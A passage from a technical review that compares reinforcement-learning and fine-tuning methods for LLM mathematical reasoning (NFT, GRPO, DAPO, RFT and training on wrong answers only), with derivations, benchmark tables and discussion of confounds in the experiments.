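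Chen and colleagues see this as a partial justification for GRPO's scoring, which began as a practical device. It justifies subtracting the mean, but not dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean gives scores of +0.75 and −0.25, which already have the 3-to-1 ratio that NFT's mixture requires. The division only changes how much this question counts relative to others, and NFT does not require a particular weighting. With $\omega(q) = 1-\hat r_q$, NFT matches Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division. The main NFT runs used this weight, so they are closer to Dr. GRPO than to GRPO.

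*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that when rewards are binary, the updates made by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, look like supervised learning. NFT extends this similarity to wrong answers, so its agreement with reinforcement learning is less surprising than the two derivations make it seem.

### What happens as the answers get older

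NFT and GRPO agree exactly only on the first of the 16 steps in each round, while the trained policy still equals the old one. GRPO multiplies the push on a token's log-probability by $R$, and drops the push once the token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. NFT has no such cut-off. The table compares the pushes for $\hat r_q = 0.25$, with the same question weight for both methods, NFT's default floor of 1, and GRPO cut-offs at 0.8 and 1.28.

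| Likelihood ratio $R$ | Right token, GRPO | Right token, NFT | Wrong token, GRPO | Wrong token, NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.73 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1.2 | 2.08 | 1.73 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.73 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

GRPO and NFT differ only mildly on tokens in wrong answers. If a token has lost half its probability, GRPO stops pushing it down, while NFT still pushes with a bit less than half the original strength. When the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1, the two methods give nearly the same update. Above 1 the updates are identical, because the floor holds NFT's multiplier at 1.

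For tokens in right answers, Chen and colleagues plot NFT's gradient with respect to $R$, which falls from 1.73 at $R = 1$ to 1.15 at $R = 1.5$. But the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability, which the table shows, stays at 1.73 as $R$ grows. In ordinary imitation, this gradient is constant too. The gradient with respect to the token's logit shrinks only as the token's probability approaches 1.

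It isn't clear which treatment works better, but one study's results favour GRPO's treatment of right tokens over NFT's. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared similar options using right answers only. Its RAFT method, which is RFT with fresh samples in every round, averaged 52.3% on three maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RAFT++, which multiplies by $R$ and adds a cut-off as GRPO does, averaged 56.1%. Multiplying by $R$ without a cut-off worked less well than plain RAFT.

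*From log π to π* (2026) describes a method whose gradient weights decay gradually instead of dropping to zero. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it averaged 56.7% across six maths benchmarks, against 53.6% for GRPO. The method differs from NFT, but the result suggests that a hard cut-off discards something useful.

### Results on two Qwen models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-32B, a general one, on DAPO-Math-17k with the procedure described in the previous section. The six benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The first three come from American school competitions and have few problems, so their scores are averaged over 32 answers per problem.

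The strongest competing method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It samples extra questions to replace those whose answers are all right or all wrong, raises the upper clipping limit and penalises overlong answers.

| Method | 7B average | Gain | 32B average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | | 29.6 | |
| RFT | 48.3 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 23.2 |
| DPO (modified) | 48.9 | 17.3 | | |
| GRPO | 49.5 | 17.9 | | |
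| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | 18.2 | | |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 19.6 | 59.9 | 30.3 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 20.1 | 59.2 | 29.6 |

NFT and DAPO performed about equally well. NFT's lead at 7B comes entirely from AMC 2023, where it scored 88.5 and DAPO scored 85.0. On the other five benchmarks, DAPO averaged 44.5 and NFT 44.3. DAPO's lead at 32B comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it scored 44.1 and NFT scored 37.8. NFT learned about as fast as DAPO in 7B training curves from three or four runs per method.

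*MGE-PO* (2026) gives some outside support for DAPO's lead over GRPO. It reports one run of each on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which DAPO averaged 42.7 and GRPO averaged 41.4 on four of the same benchmarks.

NFT's lead over RFT is larger but uneven at 7B. NFT scored 8.8 points higher than RFT on AMC 2023 and 4.9 points higher on AIME 2025, but 1.7 points lower on AIME 2024. At 32B, NFT scored higher on all six benchmarks, by as much as 12.4 points on AIME 2025.

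### How much imitation already delivers

RFT achieved 83% of NFT's gain with the 7B model (16.7 of 20.1 points) and 78% with the 32B model (23.2 of 29.6 points). Chen and colleagues put the 32B figure at 80% and attribute the other 20% to wrong answers.

These shares depend on the starting score, which varies widely with test conditions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 on MATH500 in the NFT experiments, 47.1 in *MGE-PO* and 41.3 in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. RFT achieved 76% of NFT's gain on this benchmark when measured from 69.0, but its share would be 92% if the same final scores were measured from 41.3.

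Before fine-tuning, a model can lose many points by rambling or failing to state a clear answer, and training can recover those points without teaching it any mathematics. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for stating a final answer within the length limit, correct or not. Accuracy on sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Some of RFT's gain probably comes from fixing the same problems.

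The 80–20 split measures what wrong answers add when the model is already learning from right ones, so it also doesn't mean that wrong answers contain only a fifth of the useful information. At the first step of a round, both kinds of answer push the model in the same direction on average, so either might produce most of the gain by itself. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) got strong results from wrong answers alone in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

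### Variety or selection

Entropy fell during RFT at both model sizes but rose under NFT and DAPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of answers may partly explain NFT's lead, because a model that explores more has more to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues saw a similar contrast between GRPO and RAFT++ on both a Qwen and a Llama model. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its entropy dropped quickly. Its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it. When they raised the upper cut-off for RAFT++ to 1.28 on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and progress slowed less late in training. Raising the cut-off may therefore provide some of the benefit of training on wrong answers without using them.

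Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, argue that RFT is not limited by how much it explores. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols under known rules, which let them check every step. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. RFT again improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The RFT model tried many new steps, but most were invalid shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts appeared in answers that still reached the right symbol, so RFT imitated them along with the valid steps.

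GRPO suppresses such shortcuts by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. If a step appears in $k^+$ of the $n^+$ right answers and $k^-$ of the $n^-$ wrong ones, the net push on it is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n^+} - \frac{k^-}{n^-}$$

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 right answers and 9 of 12 wrong ones. RFT trains only on the right answers, so it reinforces the shortcut twice. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a smaller share of the right answers (0.5) than of the wrong ones (0.75). NFT does the same when the answers are freshly sampled from the current model, regardless of how much weight it gives the question.

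Both explanations could be true, but they require different remedies. A looser cut-off can preserve variety, but it doesn't help the model tell valid steps from invalid ones. The evidence for selection is more direct because Abdulsalam and colleagues could check each step, but their main task is much simpler than competition mathematics.

### Question weights and the penalty floor

Chen and colleagues tried three question weights: a constant, $1-\hat r_q$ and $\sqrt{(1-\hat r_q)/\hat r_q}$. The last two, which give more weight to hard questions, performed about equally well, and both beat the constant.

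The likely reason is that a constant weight favours easy questions. If a model solves one question 15 times in 16 and another only once, the easy question supplies 15 right answers and gets 15 times the total upward push. With a weight of $1-\hat r_q$, the two questions get equal totals, and a question the model solves half the time gets the most. GRPO also gives the most weight to questions the model solves half the time. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that with binary rewards, GRPO weights each question by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate.

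The other ablation led Chen and colleagues to set the floor $\epsilon$ to 1 instead of a value near zero. The exact likelihood objective puts a larger penalty on wrong tokens that have become more likely. A floor of 1 moves NFT away from that objective and towards GRPO, which treats these tokens the same way apart from the question weight. NFT's practical success is therefore only partial evidence for its theory.

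### Weak points in the comparison

The methods shared their training data, code and most settings, but the baselines differed from NFT in more than their use of wrong answers.

RFT weighted all questions equally, while NFT weighted each question by $1-\hat r_q$. Equal weighting did worse in the ablation, so some of the 3.4-point gap at 7B may come from the weighting. RFT also had no likelihood ratio or cut-off, and adding these gained 3.8 points in Xiong and colleagues' work. Both methods dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, because Chen and colleagues made RFT by setting the loss on wrong answers to zero in the NFT code.

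For the DPO baseline, Chen and colleagues used InfoNCA, a generalisation of DPO to larger groups, because ordinary DPO needs pairs and the models had produced 16 unpaired answers per question. InfoNCA treats the answers as options in a multiple-choice problem and scores each by how much more likely it has become. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the target is 0.25 for each of them and zero for the rest. With one right and one wrong answer, the loss reduces to that of DPO.

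InfoNCA was unstable, so Chen and colleagues added an imitation term. They also tried three values of $\beta$, which scales the scores, and reported the best result. The average of 48.9 therefore comes from a blend of DPO and imitation, and is only 0.6 points above RFT. We can infer little from it about how DPO would do by itself. Xiong and colleagues ran DPO on pairs in repeated rounds and got 48.8% on their three benchmarks, 3.5 points below plain RAFT.

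At 32B, DAPO allowed contexts of 32,000 tokens, against 16,000 for NFT and RFT, although Chen and colleagues found that the shorter limit had little effect on NFT. DAPO also kept its graded penalty for long answers. Given these differences and the close scores, the results can't establish whether NFT or DAPO is the better algorithm.

### Wrong answers or dropped questions

Xiong and colleagues investigated why GRPO works. They drew on about 860,000 maths problems, sampled four answers per question and tuned each method separately. Besides RAFT and GRPO, they tested a simple version of REINFORCE that gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. Their Reinforce-Rej does the same but drops questions whose four answers are all right or all wrong. The averages cover MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

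| Method | Wrong answers in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | None | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | From questions with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | From questions with mixed results | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO leads RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Dropping all-wrong questions can't explain this lead, because RAFT++ doesn't train on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers could explain at most this small lead, and some of it could come from other differences. For example, RAFT++ still imitates answers to questions the model always gets right, whereas GRPO ignores those questions.

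Dropping questions matters much more in the comparison with REINFORCE. GRPO outscores REINFORCE by 2.4 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama, and Reinforce-Rej closes both gaps. When all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all of them and has no right answer to make more likely. On Llama, using wrong answers this way gave worse results than not using them.

In a further ablation, run only on Llama, removing questions whose sampled answers were all wrong improved REINFORCE the most. Removing only those whose answers were all right did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added little more. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it discards the questions with all-wrong answers.

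One result from Xiong and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives every answer in an all-wrong group a score of zero, which should help about as much as removing the group. However, subtracting the mean didn't improve the reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues take the drift as a sign of instability, but all-wrong questions can't have caused it.

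All-wrong questions may also matter less for stronger models. *UCPO* (2026) found that they were common early in Llama-3.1-8B's training on DAPO-Math-17k but soon became rare. This is consistent with Reinforce-Rej improving on REINFORCE by less on Qwen (2.5 points) than on Llama (4.3 points).

Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the NFT experiments, where wrong answers appeared to add 3.4 points at 7B. The RFT that Chen and colleagues ran resembles RAFT more than RAFT++, and GRPO beat RAFT by 4.0 points on the same Qwen model. A stronger imitation baseline might have narrowed NFT's lead considerably. No experiment has yet compared NFT directly with RAFT++.

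### When imitation uses old samples

Chaudhry found a much larger gap between RFT and GRPO. The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of integers and report one number, such as how many remain. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 100 questions of mixed difficulty. For RFT, the model wrote 192 answers to each question before training began. GRPO used the same total of 19,200 answers but sampled them from the current model during training.

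In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO raised the model's score on the test problems from 67.3% to 78.8%, while RFT raised it to 69.6%. RFT's gain was therefore 20% of GRPO's, whereas in the experiments of Chen and colleagues it was about 80% of NFT's. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain RFT's small gain, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each set of questions and used a single existing recipe for GRPO.

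Choosing better questions did not close the gap between RFT and GRPO. Chaudhry restricted RFT to the questions GRPO can learn from, which are the 73 that the untrained model had answered both correctly and incorrectly in eight attempts. Chaudhry had predicted before training that this would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points. That drop is close to the variation from testing the same model on different machines, so the filter probably did no harm, but it clearly didn't help.

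Fresh samples helped somewhat. Three rounds of RFT on the same 73 questions, each using new answers from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between RFT and GRPO there. Learning from wrong answers could explain the rest, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and drew more answers. Chaudhry did not test these differences separately.

The RFT data also leaned heavily towards easy questions. Hard questions made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct answers, and GRPO made most of its gains on hard test problems. Limiting the answers per question might have helped RFT, much as question weights help NFT. The 80% figure therefore applies to RFT that keeps sampling from the improving model, and imitating a single batch of old answers can achieve far less.

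### Larger models and other model families

Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers become more important as models grow, because a large model already imitates well. NFT's lead over RFT was 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B, but as a share of NFT's total gain it rose only from 17% to 22%. The models also differed in ways besides size, since the 7B model was specialised in mathematics and was limited to much shorter answers.

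*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compared GRPO with a version of RAFT on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. When the models were trained to pick the correct program from a list of two to five, GRPO led by about 12.6 points at every size, so on this measure wrong answers did not become more useful in larger models. When the models had to rank all the programs, GRPO's lead grew from 7.2 points at 1.5B to 10.8 at 14B. RAFT's training reward also stalled or declined in the larger models. The effect of size seems to depend on the task, and possibly on how long training lasts.

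All the NFT language-model results come from the Qwen2.5 family, and reinforcement learning can behave differently on other models. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the average score of Llama-3.2-1B by only 0.7 points and that training was typically unstable, but the larger Llama model used by Xiong and colleagues gained 15.3 points from GRPO. Because NFT makes nearly the same updates as GRPO, it could have similar problems on small Llama models.

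There appears to be no independent replication of NFT on another family of language models. Later work has instead applied the idea to other areas, such as robot control in *π-StepNFT* (2026). The closest supporting evidence for language models comes from *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose fine-tuning loss weights right and wrong answers by their rewards. RIFT consistently outperformed RFT on mathematics with several base models. This supports using wrong answers in supervised training, but RIFT has no implicit negative policy, so it doesn't test the part specific to NFT.

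## Training only on wrong answers

To find out how much a model can learn from wrong answers alone, Zhu and colleagues split reinforcement learning with an answer checker into two parts, one that only raises the probability of right answers and one, negative sample reinforcement (NSR), that only lowers the probability of wrong ones. In mathematics, training with NSR alone improved accuracy nearly as much as methods that use both parts, and it preserved more variety in the model's answers. But NSR fails on tasks where the model almost never finds a right answer.

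### Two halves of one reward

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong answer −1. The expected reward on a question is then the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{a\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(a \mid q) \;-\; \sum_{a\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

Positive-only training maximises the total probability of right answers, and NSR minimises the total probability of wrong answers. These totals add up to 1, so with exact gradients both methods would change the model in the same way, much as training on right answers and training on wrong answers do at NFT's first step.

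Positive-only training and NSR differ because training estimates each gradient from a few sampled answers. Positive-only training makes the sampled right answers more likely and all other answers less likely, including right answers that weren't sampled. If the only right answer in a batch about Roger's tennis balls begins with "2 × 3 = 6", an answer that begins with the equally valid "5 + 3 = 8" becomes less likely. NSR makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, and answers outside the sample tend to become more likely.

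Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. In each round, the model answered 1,024 questions eight times each. NSR discarded the right answers and positive-only training discarded the wrong ones, so both learned from fewer answers than GRPO and PPO. Positive-only training used a clipped likelihood ratio, which makes it much the same as RAFT++.

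NSR is essentially the reversed imitation loss that ruined models in the unlearning experiments, but it is safer here because it uses fresh samples in every round. NSR also stops lowering a token's probability once it has dropped to 80% of its value at the start of the round.

Fresh samples matter a good deal for this kind of training. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) concludes that updates on fresh samples can safely use both rewards and penalties, while updates on older samples work better with more emphasis on the rewards. The paper supports this with a simplified decision problem and experiments on language models.

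### What one penalty does to the next token

If a possible next token $v$ has the logit $z_v$, the softmax function gives it the probability

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the token $y$ appeared in a wrong answer. Training lowers $p_y$ by moving every logit against its effect on $p_y$. Raising $z_y$ increases both the numerator and the denominator of $p_y$, while raising another token's logit increases only the denominator. Differentiating gives

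$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_y} = p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_v} = -\,p_y\, p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

A gradient step therefore changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = -\,p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\,p_y\, p_v$$

For example, suppose that after "5 + 6 =" the model gives 12 a probability of 0.5, 11 a probability of 0.3 and 10 a probability of 0.2. It writes 12, and the checker rejects the answer. With a step size of 1, the logit of 12 falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the logit of 11 rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the logit of 10 rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The table shows the result.

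| Next token | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong, sampled) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| 11 (right) | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.36 |
| 10 (wrong) | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.23 |

The right token, 11, receives about two thirds of the probability that 12 loses, but only because it was already more likely than the other alternatives. The update contains no information about which of the remaining tokens is right, so if the model had given 10 a higher probability than 11, most of the probability would have gone to 10. Zhu and colleagues describe this as redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs.

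NSR barely changes the logits of tokens that the model is nearly certain of. At a probability of 0.99 the logit changes by −0.99 × 0.01, or about −0.01, and at 0.999 by about −0.001. Most tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary words, punctuation and routine steps that the model writes with near certainty, so NSR has little effect on them. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, pushes a token down harder the more probable it is. The drawback of NSR is that it also barely penalizes a mistake that the model makes with 99.9% confidence.

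The formula also gives very small changes for very unlikely tokens, but this is true only on average. Zhu and colleagues trained with a loss that uses the likelihood ratio, which is $p_y$ divided by its value under the old policy. At the start of a round, the push on a sampled token's logit is therefore $1 - p_y$ instead of $p_y(1-p_y)$. In the example, the three changes double to −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets almost the full push when the model samples it, but that happens only about once in a thousand attempts.

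Positive-only training reverses the signs of the logit updates. If the model writes 11 in a right answer, the logit of 11 rises and the other two fall. This is harmless after "5 + 6 =", where only one continuation is right, but many steps in a solution have several good continuations. Training on one of them takes probability from the rest, so the model is more likely to sample the same one next time. These updates also continue after the model has learned to solve the question, whereas NSR makes no update on a question once all the sampled answers are right.

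An entropy bonus, a common way to preserve variety, is an extra reward for spreading out the predictions. Zhu and colleagues show why it differs from NSR. The bonus changes each logit in proportion to $-p_v(\log p_v + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy, so it lowers probable tokens and raises improbable ones whether or not they are right. If a model rightly gives one token a probability of 0.97 and two bad alternatives 0.02 and 0.01, their logits change in proportion to −0.12, +0.08 and +0.04. All the methods in their comparison used the same very small entropy bonus, so it can't explain the differences between them.

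### One attempt and 256 attempts

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models by sampling 256 answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256).

| Test and attempts | Before training | Positive-only | NSR | PPO | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
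| MATH, 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025, 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AMC23, 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| AMC23, 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

With one attempt on MATH, NSR achieved 93% of PPO's gain and positive-only training achieved 81%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so training on either half of the reward must teach the model much of the same thing. This agrees with the calculation that the two halves have identical exact gradients. It also supports the earlier suspicion that RFT's large share of NFT's gain doesn't show that wrong answers carry little information.

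The methods differ more when the model gets many attempts. Before training, 3.1% of the MATH problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts. Positive-only training raised this to 8.8%, although it made the average attempt much better. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but it stopped finding some of its rare solutions to hard problems. NSR improved the average attempt slightly more and left the unsolved share at 3.1%.

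The model trained only on correct answers fell behind the untrained model at 4 attempts on MATH and 8 on AMC23. On AIME 2025 it stayed within a point of the untrained model from 16 attempts to 128. The model trained with NSR was ahead of the untrained model on all three tests until the number of attempts became very large, when the two were level on MATH and AMC23.

The evidence from MATH is the strongest, because the other two tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so NSR's lead of 6.6 points over the untrained model at 256 attempts is a difference of two problems. AMC23 has 40, and the pass@1 scores of all the trained models are within 1.7 points of each other, which is less than one problem. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@256, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and checking the number doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to it.

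The comparison with PPO and GRPO is slightly biased towards NSR. Zhu and colleagues trained PPO and GRPO with a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but left it out of NSR and positive-only training because they got better results without it.

Positive-only training quickly lowered entropy on the test problems, and accuracy rose fast before levelling off. NSR kept entropy close to that of the untrained model, while PPO and GRPO came in between. Positive-only training also had the most training questions on which all eight answers were right, and NSR had the fewest, with PPO and GRPO again in between. NSR kept more alternatives available on hard questions.

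The results with Qwen3-4B show most clearly that NSR can bring out an ability the model already has. This model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a faster mode that skips this reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the faster mode. NSR brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model achieves in thinking mode, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and its pass@k scores on MATH and AMC23 fell substantially. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that positive-only training tends to reinforce whatever the model currently does most, which here was answering without using its full ability.

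Qwen models are unusually good at mathematics, so results on other models matter. Zhu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 version adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to its abstract, NSR consistently improves results for every number of attempts up to 256, but the abstract doesn't separate the results for the three models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also trains three models on one half of the reward at a time, but all three derive from Qwen.

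### Adding back some of the reward

NSR scored slightly below PPO and GRPO with one attempt, and positive-only training lost ground with many. Zhu and colleagues therefore combined the two halves but gave right answers a much smaller weight:

$$J_{\text{W}}(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{a\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(a \mid q) \;-\; \sum_{a\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Weighted-REINFORCE gives a right answer a reward of $\lambda$ and a wrong one a reward of −1, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary REINFORCE, and setting it to 0 gives NSR.

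If 4 of 16 answers are right, Weighted-REINFORCE gives the right answers a total upward weight of 0.4 and the wrong answers a total downward weight of 12. These totals are equal only when about 91% of the answers are right, whereas GRPO always makes them equal. With exact gradients, changing $\lambda$ would only change the step size, because the gradients from right and wrong answers point in the same direction. In practice, it changes how strongly training favours the particular right answers in the sample.

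On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE matched PPO's 76.6% with one attempt and had the best or joint best score at every number of attempts up to 64. On AIME 2025, it was best or joint best except with a single attempt, where positive-only training led by a point. It solved 17 of the 30 problems in 256 attempts, one more than NSR. On AMC23, it did about as well as NSR. These are good results for such a simple change, but Zhu and colleagues report results only for $\lambda = 0.1$, not $\lambda = 1$, so we can't tell how much of the advantage over PPO and GRPO comes from the smaller weight and how much from using plain REINFORCE.

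The small reward for right answers also seems to keep training stable. When Zhu and colleagues trained for hundreds of gradient steps, NSR's performance declined noticeably, but Weighted-REINFORCE's did not. Hundreds of steps is not very long, since the main NFT runs took just over 5,000. Zhu and colleagues conclude that NSR alone may not protect the model's existing knowledge well enough, and suggest using it as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

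They don't establish what causes the decline, but the overlap between right and wrong answers probably contributes. Deng and colleagues measured the effects of this overlap in GRPO. GRPO also trains on right answers, which makes the shared steps more likely again, whereas NSR trains only on wrong answers. *ResRL* (2026) cites the overlap as one reason NSR improves pass@k more than pass@1, and proposes a method that penalises errors while sparing what they share with correct answers. The method outperformed both NSR and GRPO across twelve benchmarks.

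Another possible cause is that NSR gives the model no correct answer to train toward. A little of the probability it takes from errors may go to poor continuations that the model has not yet sampled. Including a correct answer in the batch, even with a weight of 0.1, moves some of the probability back to text known to be correct.

### When the model can't find the right answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, suspected that NSR's success depended on how well the model could already do the task. They called this ability "model-task alignment", which is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense, and measured it with pass@k before training. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles, using DAPO with all the answers, only the right ones or only the wrong ones. Each run lasted 300 steps.

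The tests in the table include SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of artificial puzzle, and three parts of KOR-Bench, which measures whether a model can apply rules that don't depend on prior knowledge. In the "Operation" part, the model has to calculate with newly defined symbols.

| Model and test | Before training | NSR | Positive-only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
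| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Puzzle | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

With Qwen, NSR achieved 92% of DAPO's gain on mathematics. On SynLogic, it produced no gain with either model. The SynLogic puzzles were learnable, because Qwen's score rose from 1.5 to 24.8 with positive-only training and to 42.6 with DAPO.

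The token gradient predicts this failure. Suppose the model is again choosing between 12, 10 and the right token, 11, but now gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. If it writes 12 and is penalised, more than 99.9% of the probability that 12 loses in a small step goes to 10. If it then writes 10 and is penalised, most of the probability that 10 loses goes back to 12.

Across many samples, the right token does gain a little. At the start of a round, each sampled 12 or 10 raises the logit of 11 by 0.01, while a sampled 11 raises its own logit by 0.99. The model writes an error 99 times in 100, so the average gain is the same in both kinds of training. But with NSR the gain is spread over many updates that mostly shift probability between errors. Those shifts are much larger than the gain, and in a real batch they cancel out only roughly. Positive-only training gets the whole gain from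 the roughly one sample in 100 that is correct. Chen and colleagues' theorem that wrong answers are sufficient assumes unlimited data, so this problem doesn't arise there.

Wu and colleagues also found that NSR slowed the fall in entropy, as it had for Zhu and colleagues, but this brought no benefit on the logic tasks. Variety helps only when the right answer is among the alternatives that the model keeps open.

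Training on wrong answers alone added nothing on these puzzles, but combining them with right answers helped. DAPO, which uses both, outscored positive-only training on SynLogic by 17.8 points with Qwen and 8.0 with Llama. A plausible explanation is that the right answers raise the model's success rate until it is high enough for penalties to shift probability towards good alternatives. These gains support methods such as NFT, which also use both kinds of answer, better than NSR's results in mathematics do.

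The division into able and unable models is less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. They classify Llama as weak in mathematics, yet NSR achieved 72% of DAPO's gain on MATH500 and outscored positive-only training. They count the same model as strong on the Operation questions, where NSR achieved only 44% of DAPO's gain. NSR's success probably depends on how likely the model is to answer its training questions correctly. A model that solves a third of the problems has plenty of right answers to shift towards, even if another model solves more.

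Their version of NSR may also be weaker on hard questions than the original. They kept the other DAPO settings, which presumably include scoring each answer relative to its group. If so, each wrong answer scores only −0.26 when one answer in 16 is right, and a group with no right answers gives no signal. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a full −1. Full penalties probably would not have rescued NSR on SynLogic, though, since Xiong and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers to questions with no right answers made a small Llama model worse.

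### How much of the gain comes from the errors

Some of NSR's gain on Qwen may not come from information about mistakes. When Wu and colleagues assigned rewards at random, Qwen's score on MATH500 still rose by 16.7 points, and rewarding only the answer's format raised it by 14.5. NSR raised it by 27.9, so correctly identifying wrong answers does seem to help, but each of the other two rewards produced more than half that gain. They found a similar dependence on prior ability when they based the reward on a majority vote among the model's own answers.

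Random rewards lowered Llama's MATH500 score by 5.7 points, while NSR raised it by 4.4. The NSR gain is much smaller than Qwen's, but it is better evidence that the model learned from its errors, because random rewards made Llama worse.

Qwen's training data may also have included some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of MATH500 and 34% of AMC23. Wu and colleagues doubt that leakage explains the results, because several of the surprising training methods also worked on the Operation questions, where they found no sign of it. Their argument is reasonable, but leakage could still inflate the gains in mathematics if training helps the model reproduce right answers it has already memorized.

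### Prohibitions and preferences

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) uses NSR to support a much broader claim about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers often pursue alignment by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but Cheng argues that it would be better to concentrate on what people reject. The title refers to the idea, which the writer Nassim Taleb popularised, that removing what is harmful is more reliable than adding what seems good.

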